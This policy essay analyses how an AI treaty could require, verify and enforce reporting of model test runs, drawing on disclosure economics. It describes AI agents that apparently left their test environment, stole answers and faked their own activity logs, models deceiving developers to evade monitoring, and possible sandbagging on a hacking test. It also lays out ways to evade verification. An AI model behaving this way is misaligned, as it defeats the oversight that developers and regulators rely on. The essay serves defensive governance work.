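California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the incident happens outside a test intended to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the risk condition would be the hardest to meet. They object that officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it meets such conditions, but the company has to report those details only if it does.

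Once an incident qualifies, California allows 15 days to report it and New York allows 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A shorter deadline would not have helped here.

The EU Code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents to be reported, normally within five days, and OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU still doesn't require an independent investigation. The paper recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

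A rule requiring a report on every test run would have covered the breach without anyone having to assess harm. An honest report would have shown that the filters were off and that the agents had left their environment and stolen answers. It would have been due even if Hugging Face had never noticed the attack.

Testers may not know what happened during a run. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research group METR, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A record based on those logs could be wrong even if no one at the company lied. The form therefore needs a twelfth field stating where the logs are and whether the model could have altered them. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve.

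### When one test becomes thousands of runs

A test run is easy to define when a team tests a finished model, but developers also run automated tests on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Suppose a developer saves two checkpoints a day for 90 days and runs 30 tests on each checkpoint, five times per test. That makes 27,000 runs, and reporting twelve fields for each run would produce 324,000 entries for a single model. Software could fill in most of them, but human reviewers could read only a small fraction.

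The EU Code distinguishes lighter tests during development from the full assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. A treaty could reduce the reporting load with a similar distinction, requiring a full record for any version that people use, inside or outside the company, and a batch record for the other checkpoints. The batch record would give the number of runs, the spread of scores and full details of the worst run.

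A developer might then try to hide a serious test in a batch. To prevent this, the treaty should require a full record for any result over its limit, whichever version it came from. A developer might also call a bad run a "pilot", or split a 60-task test into six small exercises. The treaty could state that a run begins when a model receives the first task of a listed test, whatever the developer calls it, and that partial runs on the same version count together.

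Batch records would also show how scores changed during training. If a model's hacking score rose for months and then fell sharply just before release, the developer might have trained it to refuse hacking requests, or to do badly on that particular test. Inspectors could check by running a different hacking test with the filters off.

Requiring more detail may lead fewer states to file. CBW Events raises this question about the biological weapons forms, which only about 60% of members submit even though they are much shorter than the record proposed here. The workload would probably vary more among members of an AI treaty, since a state without advanced developers could file one nil report. Only the few states with large AI companies would have to file full records, which the companies' software could generate as the tests run.

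### Boilerplate and weak tests

Companies that fill in the same form repeatedly tend to settle on safe, uninformative phrases. For example, a company could write "We used industry-standard methods to draw out the model's abilities" without disclosing how hard the testers tried. Numbers and fixed lists of options make this harder, so the form should require the hours spent, the tools used and the number of attempts, and keep free text for explanations.

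Samples of the model's outputs are also hard to replace with stock phrases. The EU Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five would often be too few. If 2% of a model's outputs are alarming, five random samples miss all of them about 90% of the time, while 200 samples miss them less than 2% of the time. The treaty body should choose the samples after the state has filed the record, so that the developer can't pick harmless ones.

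Weak tests are a harder problem because a state can report them completely and honestly. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. California leaves much of the choice of tests to developers. Its SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*.

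A test can be weak because it is too hard as well as too easy. If even experienced scientists can't do the tasks in a biology test, a model that fails them all might still be able to help a novice make a pathogen. Two questions on the STREAM checklist would help expose this weakness. One is how well people did on the same test, or why there is no comparison. The other is what result, if any, would show that the model has the dangerous ability or rule it out. If the developer can't name any result that would show the ability, the test couldn't have revealed it.

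These questions can expose a weak test only if the state runs a test and reports it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do a less rigorous risk assessment, or skip it, if it has to report only when it carries one out and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment.

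## Detecting and penalising an unreported test

A state can fill in every field truthfully and still leave a test run off the form. Under a concealment rule, other states could act on the omission only with proof that the run took place. A missing-report rule doesn't help if the state has filed a better run of the same test, because then no required result is missing. Under either rule, other states need a way to discover hidden runs and a penalty large enough to deter states from hiding them.

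### Registering runs before anyone knows the score

Under advance registration, a state notifies the treaty body before each run, naming the model version, the test and the date. The treaty body then issues the run's serial number, so the state can't leave the run out of the numbering or deny having planned it.

An organisation that doesn't report a test can still say that it cancelled the run or that a server failed. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, cite an earlier model in which compulsory registries reveal whether a drug company ran a clinical trial but don't stop the company from reporting selectively. In an AI treaty, the reporting template's field for stopped runs would make such excuses harder to use.

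Registration works best against a state that decides to hide a result only after seeing it. A state that expects a bad result could first run the test without registering it, then register and run it again only if the first run goes well.

Registration also gives rivals information about the state's laboratories. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that even a series of summary reports may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. To limit what rivals learn, a state could register only a fingerprint of each notice and publish the notice itself with the result. Rivals would know how many runs to expect, but not what the state was testing until it reported.

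### Logs that show tampering

To catch an unregistered rehearsal, inspectors need a record that the state can't edit undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. The only way to hide the change is to rewrite every later entry, and that fails if the state has deposited the log's latest fingerprint with the treaty body each day.

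If the treaty also required states to keep the logs for a fixed period, deleting an entry early would itself be a violation. Nobody would have to prove what the entry contained or why it disappeared.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that storing logs of a model's inputs and outputs adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of producing them. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because logs of ordinary use may contain patients' records or state secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest storing such data for perhaps only days, especially if checks turn up no discrepancies. The logs of a test disguised as ordinary use could then be deleted before anyone became suspicious.

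They also describe a compromise in which the state sends the verifier fingerprints of all its data, the verifier picks some at random, and the state keeps only the matching items for later analysis. This works well for detecting tests, because a test consists of many attempts. The invented hacking test in the model record above had 600. If the verifier samples 1% of all sessions, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99^600, or about 99.8%. With a sample of 0.1%, it is about 45%. Software could compare the sampled sessions with the tasks in listed tests, so that no inspector has to read customers' data.

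A state could defeat the comparison by rewording the tasks. It could also run the test on machines that keep no log, so verifiers also need a way to account for the machines.

### Accounting for computing time

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a state's declared uses of computing power are what it claims and comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A state can therefore hide a test by falsely declaring it as customer traffic, running it undeclared in a known data centre, or running it in a hidden one.

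A state that cheats rationally will pick the route least likely to expose it. As Baker and colleagues point out, the detection probability for the whole system is therefore roughly that of its weakest part. Excellent meters in known data centres achieve little if the state can test its models in an unmonitored building.

They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could cover both jobs if fully developed:

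- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The sensors would support a kind of audit. Meters count the chip-hours a data centre has used, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

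chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

Any chip-hours left over are unexplained. They are hard to estimate because the share of peak performance achieved can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the verifier assumes 50%, a common figure for training, but the state has secretly reached 52%, the state finishes its declared work early and has nearly 4% of its chip-hours to spare, or about 38,000 in every million. It could free up more by overstating how many times it ran the same job.

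### Why a test is harder to see than a training run

Those 38,000 chip-hours would be far too few to train a leading model but more than enough for a test. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips running for 60 days use 2.88 million chip-hours. If each of the 600 attempts in the invented hacking test used eight chips for the full four hours, which is probably an overestimate, the test would use 19,200 chip-hours, or 1/150 of the training run. The spare capacity is about twice that amount.

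Such a test would also be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Spread over three days in a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would use less than 0.3% of capacity. Training speed for Meta's Llama 3 model varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, according to a report that Baker and colleagues cite. They conclude that small-scale uses could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. Chip features and data intercepts might detect the test more reliably because they record what the chips are computing, but both still need substantial research.

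A test is hard to detect both because of its size and because it can look like everyday use. Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", since it needs chips, power and coordination on a scale that leaves traces before the model is finished. A tester mostly sends a model instructions and records its answers, as a paying customer might, so a sensor that could tell training from everyday use might not be able to tell a test from everyday use.

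Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Omitted tests are likely to be among the last violations that a verification system could catch.

### People who know about the run

Whistleblowers may reveal a test that meters miss. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one did. For a team of five, the chance would be about 5%. The real figures could be lower, since a state would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. A test needs far fewer people than training a model, and for this reason Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would be reliable for small-scale uses.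 They also expect automation to reduce the number of witnesses.

Their proposals for whistleblowers would make it riskier for a state to use even a small team for an unreported test. The state would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody stood out by staying to talk. Employees could see the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who ran a test on Tuesday might not know that anyone had broken a treaty, but would notice that the declaration listed no run for that day.

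Rewards could also help detect unreported tests. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines they help bring about, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false accusations, so the treaty body should pay only for reports it can confirm.

Whistleblowers in an authoritarian state risk more than their jobs. *Article X* of the draft treaty published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, including false declarations, as well as their families and close associates. Contracts that forbid such reports would be void, and retaliation would itself violate the treaty. Member states would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, supply travel documents and arrange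 safe transit. These protections are strong on paper, but the state a whistleblower most needs protection from would still control its border and could stop them from leaving.

### Inspection on request

Under *Article X*, a member state that suspects a violation could ask the treaty's agency for a challenge inspection. The agency's Executive Council would have to approve the request by majority vote, based on credible information. The host state would then have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

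These rules suit the treaty's main targets, hidden chips and prohibited training, because nobody can empty a large data centre in 24 hours while officials search the lorries. They suit omitted tests less well, because someone can delete a test log in minutes without leaving the building. Detecting an omitted test depends less on the inspectors' arrival than on whether the state has already deposited fingerprints of its logs. If it has, inspectors can prove that a deleted log is missing.

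States can disagree over how many inspections to allow. Article X would allow at most 20 a year in any one member's territory, though the Executive Council could change this limit. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. States may also hesitate to use a right of inspection once they have it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but according to a 2021 source that Baker and colleagues cite, no member had ever used one.

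The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it can establish | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | The state planned a particular run | Rehearse without registering |
| Tamper-evident log | Someone removed or changed an entry | Use a machine that keeps no log |
| Sampling of sessions | Someone gave the model tasks from a listed test | Reword the tasks |
| Computing-time audit | Chips did work that the state didn't declare | Keep the test small or inflate the declared work |
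| Whistleblowers | A run took place, and perhaps its score | Use a small, loyal team |
| Inspection on request | What the site and its records contain | Destroy records that have no outside fingerprint |

Most of this evidence will be ambiguous at first. A few thousand unexplained chip-hours could come from a hidden test or a badly calibrated meter. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or staff more intensively, and only then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

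They also note that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. This would make a concealment rule much easier to enforce, because the treaty body could penalise the refusal, which everyone can see, without having to prove the hidden test.

### The smallest fine that works

Even good detection will miss some hidden runs, so the penalty must be large enough to deter them despite the chance of escaping detection. Dahm and colleagues calculate how large it must be. In their model, a company sells a product that is either safe or unsafe, and the public initially thinks it is safe with probability q. The company may test the product. If it publishes nothing, a monitoring agency runs its own test, which exposes an unsafe product with probability ρ. When that happens, the agency also learns whether the company knew, and fines it if so. In an AI treaty, the company corresponds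 to a state, the product to a model, and the agency to an inspection body that retests models with no reported result.

Suppose the state has found that its model is unsafe. If it discloses this, it gets a payoff of zero. If it stays silent, it escapes detection with probability 1 − ρ and gets π(q′), the payoff from being believed safe with probability q′. With probability ρ it gets caught, earns nothing from the model and pays a fine, F. Silence doesn't pay if:

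(1 − ρ) × π(q′) ≤ ρ × F

The smallest fine that secures disclosure is therefore:

F = ((1 − ρ) / ρ) × π(q′)

The remaining step is to find q′, the probability that a model is safe when its state has reported nothing and the monitor has found nothing. Imagine 1,000 models without results, 600 of them safe, from states that other countries expect to report honestly. If the monitor catches half of the unsafe ones, it exposes 200 and leaves 800, of which 600 are safe. The probability of safety among the remaining models has risen from 0.6 to 0.75. In general:

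q′ = q / (1 − ρ(1 − q))

Better monitoring makes a state's silence more reassuring when inspectors have found no unreported test. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect. A state that hides a test from a good inspector therefore gains more than one that hides a test from a poor inspector, because others are more likely to believe it has nothing to report.

The table uses q = 0.6 and π = 100q′², so that a model known to be safe is worth 100. The last column is for a monitor that looks only for concealed results and doesn't retest the model. If readers expect honest reporting, they still put the probability of safety at 0.6 when that monitor finds nothing.

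| Detection probability, ρ | Probability of safety after silence, q′ | Payoff from undetected silence | Minimum fine if the monitor retests the model | Minimum fine if it looks only for concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 39 | 352 | 324 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 44 | 133 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 56 | 56 | 36 |

Retesting requires a larger fine, but it also finds unsafe models that nobody has tested, so it is probably still the better choice.

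A fine below the minimum can still lead the state to disclose some bad results. Suppose ρ is 0.25 and the state's own test gives a clear answer half the time. If others expect the state to hide every bad result, they trust its silence less, and a fine of 75 makes the state indifferent between hiding and disclosing. For fines between 75 and 133, the state hides some bad results and discloses others.

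Low detection probabilities are a serious problem for a treaty. At ρ = 0.02, the minimum fine is about 1,800, 18 times what the state would gain if everyone were certain its model was safe. Few governments would sign a treaty with fines that high, and fewer would pay them, although economists who study ordinary crime have often recommended combining rare checks with very high fines because checks cost money.

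Better detection usually lowers the required fine, but the confidence effect can reverse this. In an example from Dahm and colleagues, q is only 0.2 and the payoff depends on the cube of the probability of safety (1,000q′³), so only strong confidence is worth much. Raising the detection probability ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 then raises the minimum fine from 37 to 43. A treaty body that improved its inspections and cut its fines accordingly could find that states hide more. This seems most likely for a class of models that other states presume to be dangerous.

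Penalties can also discourage states from testing at all, which Dahm and colleagues consider the main cost of strict enforcement.

### When higher damages reduce disclosure

Who receives the money also matters. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, a draft of an article published in 2017, added damages to his earlier model of managers who may have no information to disclose. In the new model, a seller sometimes has a private estimate of an asset's value. If he hides it and an investigator later finds out, he pays the buyer damages in proportion to how much she overpaid. Dye found that higher damages or a higher detection probability can make the seller disclose less.

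Suppose the asset sells for 100 if the seller says nothing and would sell for 80 if he disclosed his estimate. Damages equal the overpayment of 20, and the investigator catches half of those who hide. Silence then gains the seller 20 and costs him 10 in expected damages, so he still prefers it. The same holds for any estimate that would lower the price, because damages shrink with the overpayment. More generally, if β is the ratio of damages to the overpayment, the net gain from silence is:

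(price after silence − price after disclosure) × (1 − ρβ)

As long as ρβ is below 1, damages reduce the gain but never turn it into a loss. Buyers also pay more for an asset when the seller says nothing, because they may receive damages if he has hidden something. This higher price gives more sellers a reason to stay silent. Under Dye's equation, a seller who has an even chance of receiving an estimate hides it about 39% of the time without damages, and about 44% of the time with the damages and detection probability in the example.

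Dye did find one benefit of higher damages. If the seller can invest in the asset beforehand, higher damages make him invest more, because a better asset leaves him with less bad news to hide. A developer might similarly put more work into making its model safe.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, reply that Dye's result depends on managers sticking to one strategy. In their model, a company must report on two fixed dates and may receive private news at any time between them. While the company stays silent, investors gradually lower their valuation of it, because bad news becomes a more likely explanation. Managers can be "sparing" and withhold some bad news, or "candid" and disclose everything. While managers remain sparing, higher damages reduce disclosure, as Dye found. But within a certain range, raising damages makes managers become candid sooner,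 which increases disclosure.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also question Dye's assumption that a court eventually learns exactly what the seller knew. They instead base damages on how far the company's value turns out to be below what investors expected after a long silence. A treaty body that can retest a model but can't recover the original score is in a similar position. They cite another reply, by Schantl and Wagenhofer, in which managers who hide news also suffer a fixed loss of reputation. Managers then disclose the very worst news, and higher damages need not reduce disclosure.

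These replies are theoretical, and the evidence from real companies is limited. According to Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, a 2005 study by Field, Lowry and Shu found that firms at greater risk of lawsuits were more likely to warn investors about poor earnings. It also found some evidence that early warnings reduced the risk of being sued. These findings suggest that the threat of damages can encourage disclosure, but they don't show how disclosure changes when courts raise the damages.

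Dye's effect would probably be weak between rival governments. It requires the reader to feel insured by the prospect of compensation, and no payment would reassure a government about an AI model that might attack its power grid. A treaty can avoid the problem anyway by paying fines into a fund for independent testing rather than to the misled state. In the model of Dahm and colleagues, where buyers don't receive the fine, a higher fine never increases concealment.

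### What could replace a fine

Governments seldom pay large fines to international bodies, so the treaty would probably need other penalties of equal severity. Baker and colleagues list several, including sanctions, export controls on chips, the loss of shared AI benefits, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. An attack would be far out of proportion to an unreported test. The milder measures are more plausible, but each has a different weakness.

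Suspending a state's privileges is the closest substitute for a fine, because the treaty can adjust how long the suspension lasts. Suppose access to other members' AI chips is worth 100 a year to a state, on the scale used in the table. At a detection probability of 0.25, a suspension of 16 months would match the minimum fine of 133. But a state that makes its own chips, or expects to soon, would lose little from a suspension.

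Automatic inspection is easier to justify because it also helps establish what happened. After a proven omission, the state would have to accept more inspections for a fixed period, without a new vote each time. If this raised the detection probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the suspension needed to deter another omission would fall from 16 months to about seven. The state would also lose some secrecy, which works as a penalty. The inspections must not become so intrusive that rivals want to find violations to gain access.

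Trade measures could be both large and quick. Daley proposes enhanced inspection or suspending reciprocal market access as graduated penalties. States could, for instance, ban all of a developer's models from their markets if it had hidden a test. Such a ban punishes the company that benefited from the concealment, but it also hurts customers abroad who rely on the models, so their governments might hesitate to impose it.

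The treaty should also distinguish a company's concealment from a government's. Baker and colleagues reason that a government will probably discover a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do. A government that reports the company is less likely to have been involved than one that stays silent. A treaty could therefore reduce or waive a state's penalty when it reports its own developer.

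Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty when evidence falls short of proof. Otherwise, a state might commit a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. A partial penalty is reasonable if it means extra inspections, which do limited harm to an innocent state, but harder to defend if it means a trade ban.

### Who would penalise a great power

The states with the most advanced AI models are also the hardest to punish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, leaves enforcement mainly to governments and reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes on the Council, so if an AI treaty sent violations there, either country could block penalties against itself.

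If an agreement included both the United States and China, each would be the most likely to enforce it against the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller members could rely on this rivalry, because each great power would have its own reasons to catch the other. Each would also have reasons to exaggerate what it found. If the United States accused China of hiding a test and suspended chip exports, other members would need independent evidence to judge whether it was enforcing the treaty or trying to gain an economic advantage. The treaty body should therefore decide whether a violation took place, even if it has to leave the punishment to member states.

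A great power's most obvious response is to stop complying too, for example by withholding its own test results. It needs nobody's permission to do this, and the threat might deter a rival that values the information. But carrying out the threat would leave both sides knowing less about each other's models, and third countries would lose that information too.

Some researchers want to build chips that stop working if their owner breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues say these mechanisms need safeguards against abuse, such as requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A great power would surely demand a veto over shutting down its own data centres, which would defeat the purpose.

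Agreeing on the penalties in advance would help by preventing members from bargaining over them after each violation. Under Article X, an inspection takes place only if a majority votes for it. A treaty could reverse this for proven omissions, so that the penalty takes effect unless a majority votes to stop it. A great power would then have to win a majority to escape a penalty, rather than just discourage others from voting for one.

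No procedure can make a great power accept a penalty on its own territory. Other states can only control what they sell to it, what they share with it and which of its models they admit. Losing foreign customers would matter to a company that sells its models worldwide, but much less for a model that a government keeps for its own army or intelligence services. In that case, the main deterrent would be the fear that rivals would start hiding their tests too.

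## Whether states would respond by testing less

A state that expects a bad score can avoid a penalty for hiding test results by never running the test. Whether it would do so depends mainly on what the treaty counts against it. A fully enforced rule against concealment discourages testing because a state without results has nothing to conceal, but a rule that counts a missing report against the state would penalize it for not testing.

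### The seller who tests only if he may stay silent

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) considers a seller who doesn't yet know how good his product is but can test it. According to the summary in *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020), the seller tests and discloses everything if disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test at all if disclosure is mandatory. A mandatory disclosure law can therefore leave buyers without any test results.

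The paradox arises because buyers can't see whether the seller ran a test. If they assumed he hadn't, they would pay a silent seller the average price. He could then test in secret, publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Buyers foresee this, so they suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result. The usual unraveling follows, and he discloses everything. He might prefer not to test, but he can't prove that he didn't.

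When a duty to disclose is enforced, sellers always publish what they know, so buyers can tell that a silent seller knows nothing and pay him the average price. He gains nothing on average by testing, so any cost is enough to deter him.

### Five scores and a testing cost

The example with five equally likely scores, from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), shows how large the effect could be. Now suppose that nobody knows the score until the state runs a test, and that running the test lowers the state's payoff by c points.

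If a rule against concealment is enforced, the expected penalty deters the state from hiding any test result. Silence then implies that the state hasn't tested, so it is worth 3, the average score. Testing is also worth 3 on average, minus its cost c, so the state never tests, however small c is.

Under a missing-report rule, the treaty counts any failure to report as a 1, whatever the reason. Testing still yields 3 − c, so a state does better by testing whenever c is below 2.

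If disclosure is voluntary and the rival can't see whether a state has tested, the state's decision to test depends on what the rival expects. If the rival expects no test, it values silence at 3. A state that tests secretly can then publish a 4 or a 5 and hide anything lower, which gives it (3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3.6 on average, so it gains by testing whenever c is below 0.6. If the rival expects a test, unraveling reduces the value of silence to 1, and testing is worth it whenever c is below 2.

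| Rule | Value of silence | Average payoff from testing | When the state tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced concealment rule | 3 | 3 − c | Never |
| Missing-report rule | 1 | 3 − c | c below 2 |
| Voluntary disclosure, rival expects no test | 3 | 3.6 − c | c below 0.6 |
| Voluntary disclosure, rival expects a test | 1 | 3 − c | c below 2 |

When disclosure is voluntary and a test costs between 0.6 and 2, a state will test if its rival expects it to and won't if its rival expects it not to, so either expectation can prove correct. At a cost of 1, the state will test if its rival puts the chance of a test above two-thirds, because silence is then worth less than 2.33. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, also find that testing and no testing are both possible outcomes when a test has a fixed cost. A missing-report rule removes this uncertainty because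 the treaty, not the rival's expectations, sets the value of silence.

A rule against concealment also discourages testing when it is only partly enforced. Suppose the rival expects no test, and a state that hides a result faces an expected penalty of one point. Hiding a score of 1 then yields 2 instead of 3, and the average payoff from testing falls from 3.6 to 3.2, so the state will test only if c is below 0.2. It takes an expected penalty of two points to make the state disclose a score of 1, and at that level it gains nothing from testing. Dahm and colleagues similarly find in their model that fines too small to stop concealment still reduce the incentive to test. A weakly enforced rule can therefore leave other states with fewer results, some of them still selectively disclosed.

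Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give two reasons why testing is more attractive to firms when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. A firm that tests earns more because it can withhold bad results, and a firm that doesn't test earns less because customers suspect it of withholding them. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure informs customers fully about whatever firms have learned, but firms learn less. They found no simple condition that shows which effect is larger.

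An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994), gives a reason to worry less about the lost tests, because it finds that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information. In the example, a state that can choose whether to disclose will test at a cost of 0.5, but its rival's estimate still averages 3, so the state ends up half a point worse off. If tests only changed opinions, that money would be wasted. But Shavell distinguishes information that only gives foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing tested. A safety test can provide the second kind, because a developer can repair or withhold a model that fails. For AI, too little testing is surely a greater danger than too much.

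### Why the shape of the payoff matters

The concealment rule stopped all testing in the example partly because every point was worth the same to the state. Suppose instead that the payoff is the square of the score the rival believes. Silence under an enforced concealment rule is then worth 3² = 9, while testing yields an average of (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25) / 5 = 11, minus the cost c. The state tests whenever c is below 2, because the gain from scoring 5 is larger than the loss from scoring 1.

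If the state instead values a model at the square root of its score, an untested model is worth about 1.73 and a tested one about 1.68 on average, so the state would refuse even a free test. A government that fears a bad headline more than it values a good one would be in this position.

Dahm and colleagues give the general condition for a test that shows a model to be either safe or unsafe. If q is the probability that the model is safe and π(q) is the state's payoff when others believe that probability, the condition is:

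π(q) < q × π(1)

The left side is the payoff from staying untested. The right side is the average payoff from testing and reporting honestly, which counts a model proved unsafe as worth nothing. A state that must report every result will pay anything for a test only if the right side is larger. If the payoff is 100q², as in the earlier calculation of the minimum fine, and q = 0.6, staying untested is worth 36 and a conclusive test is worth 60 on average.

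Inspections can reduce that difference, because the confidence effect makes an untested model worth more. In the same example, if a test gives a clear answer half the time and the fine is large enough to secure honest reporting, the state would pay up to about 11 for the test at a detection probability of 0.1, 7.5 at 0.5, and about 2 at 0.9. Raising the fine doesn't have this effect once it is large enough to deter concealment, because nobody pays it. Better detection doesn't have this effect either if the inspector looks only for hidden results and doesn't retest models.

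A state may run fewer tests if it can rely on an inspector to retest. This is a drawback of retesting, but not a decisive one, because the inspector's tests partly replace the lost ones.

Dahm and colleagues also show that an intermediate level of enforcement may be best. In their example, a company can test a product for free, the product has a 60% chance of being harmful, and one of its two customers would suffer more harm than the other. The table gives total welfare, which counts profits, benefits, harm and the cost of inspection.

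| Detection probability | Fine | What the company does | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Tests and hides bad results | 480 |
| 0.09 | 5,000 | Tests and reports honestly | 439 |
| 0.34 | 990 | Tests and reports honestly | 505 |
| 0.63 | 300 | Doesn't test | 451 |

With few inspections, neither customer buys without proof of safety, so reports of bad results change nothing and the inspections are wasted. At an inspection level of 0.34, the less vulnerable customer trusts the inspector enough to buy unless somebody finds a problem, while the other still wants proof. At 0.63, both buy without proof, and the company has no reason to test. The example is sensitive to the cost of testing, however, because in the best case the company gains almost nothing from testing. Even a small cost would require more inspections and reduce the advantage.

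### What shape a state's payoff has

It is hard to generalize about how a state's payoff varies with its rivals' confidence. For drug companies, Dahm and colleagues cite estimates that the most successful tenth of new drugs earned 52% of the total value, which suggests that the market rewards high quality disproportionately. AI developers might face a similar reward if customers strongly preferred the safest model. Governments deciding whether to sign a trade deal or share chips may care more about whether a rival's models are acceptable than how good they are.

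If a treaty decides which models a state may deploy, the state gains an extra benefit once a model's score reaches the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 3 and the treaty body judges an untested model by the average score. The untested model would pass, and testing would reduce its chance of passing from 100% to 60%, so the state has a strong reason not to test. If the pass mark were 4, the untested model would fail and testing would give it a 40% chance of passing, so the state would test if the cost were low enough.

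The treaty can avoid this dependence on the pass mark by barring every model without a reported result. With a pass mark of 3, testing then raises the chance of approval from zero to 60%. If approval is worth 10 points to the state, it will test whenever testing costs less than 6 points. This default, recommended earlier for its simplicity, therefore also encourages testing.

### When the state already suspects the answer

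The examples so far assume that the state knows no more than its rivals before it tests. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that owners often know more than buyers about their assets even before they investigate. Earlier research had found that mandatory disclosure is the best rule for sales when both sides start equally informed. Bar-Gill and Porat show that mandatory disclosure does not give the best outcome when the owner starts out knowing more, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient.

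An AI developer usually has some idea of what a formal test will find, because its staff have used the model for months. Suppose the state has a hint about whether the score is promising (3, 4 or 5) or worrying (1 or 2). Under an enforced concealment rule, a state with a promising hint expects 4 − c from testing. If c is below 1, that is more than the 3 it would get from staying silent if silence revealed nothing, so it tests. Silence then reveals a worrying hint, so it is worth 1.5. A state with a worrying hint expects only 1.5 − c from testing, so it stays silent.

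The state does more testing than in the basic example, but it tests the models that are probably safe instead of the probably dangerous ones, which need testing more. Rivals can infer from the state's silence that a model is probably unsafe, but neither they nor the state learns whether it is merely weak on safety or very dangerous.

A missing-report rule does better here, though less well than before. It treats silence as a score of 1, so a state with a worrying hint tests if c is below 0.5. Under voluntary disclosure, the limit is 0.25 if rivals already assume that a silent state has had a worrying hint, because the state can report a 2 and hide a 1. If the treaty bars deployment below a score of 3, such a state won't test under any rule, because its model can't pass. A missing-report rule still keeps the model out of use in that case, but a concealment rule doesn't.

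### Testing in the open

Advance registration and tamper-evident logs, described in the previous section, make it easier to see whether a state has run a test. This could backfire under a concealment rule, because a state that has not tested can use those records to show that it has no results to conceal.

*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) compares open and hidden evidence gathering when evidence costs money. The sender, who gathers the evidence, wants the reader to think well of a project and may pay a certifier to confirm the findings. If the reader can watch the sender gather evidence, the sender gathers none, because honest evidence can't improve the reader's opinion on average and so isn't worth paying for. If the gathering is hidden, the sender can't credibly commit to gathering none, and it gathers some when evidence is cheap enough and the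 certification fee is moderate. The reader is never worse off with hidden gathering and is sometimes better off.

They also find that free certification can be worse for the reader than certification for a fee. If certification is free but gathering evidence is costly, the sender learns nothing and has the certifier confirm that. A verified "not tested" entry under an AI treaty would similarly certify ignorance. A treaty has a simpler remedy than charging a fee, because it can attach a consequence to the entry itself, such as a bar on deployment.

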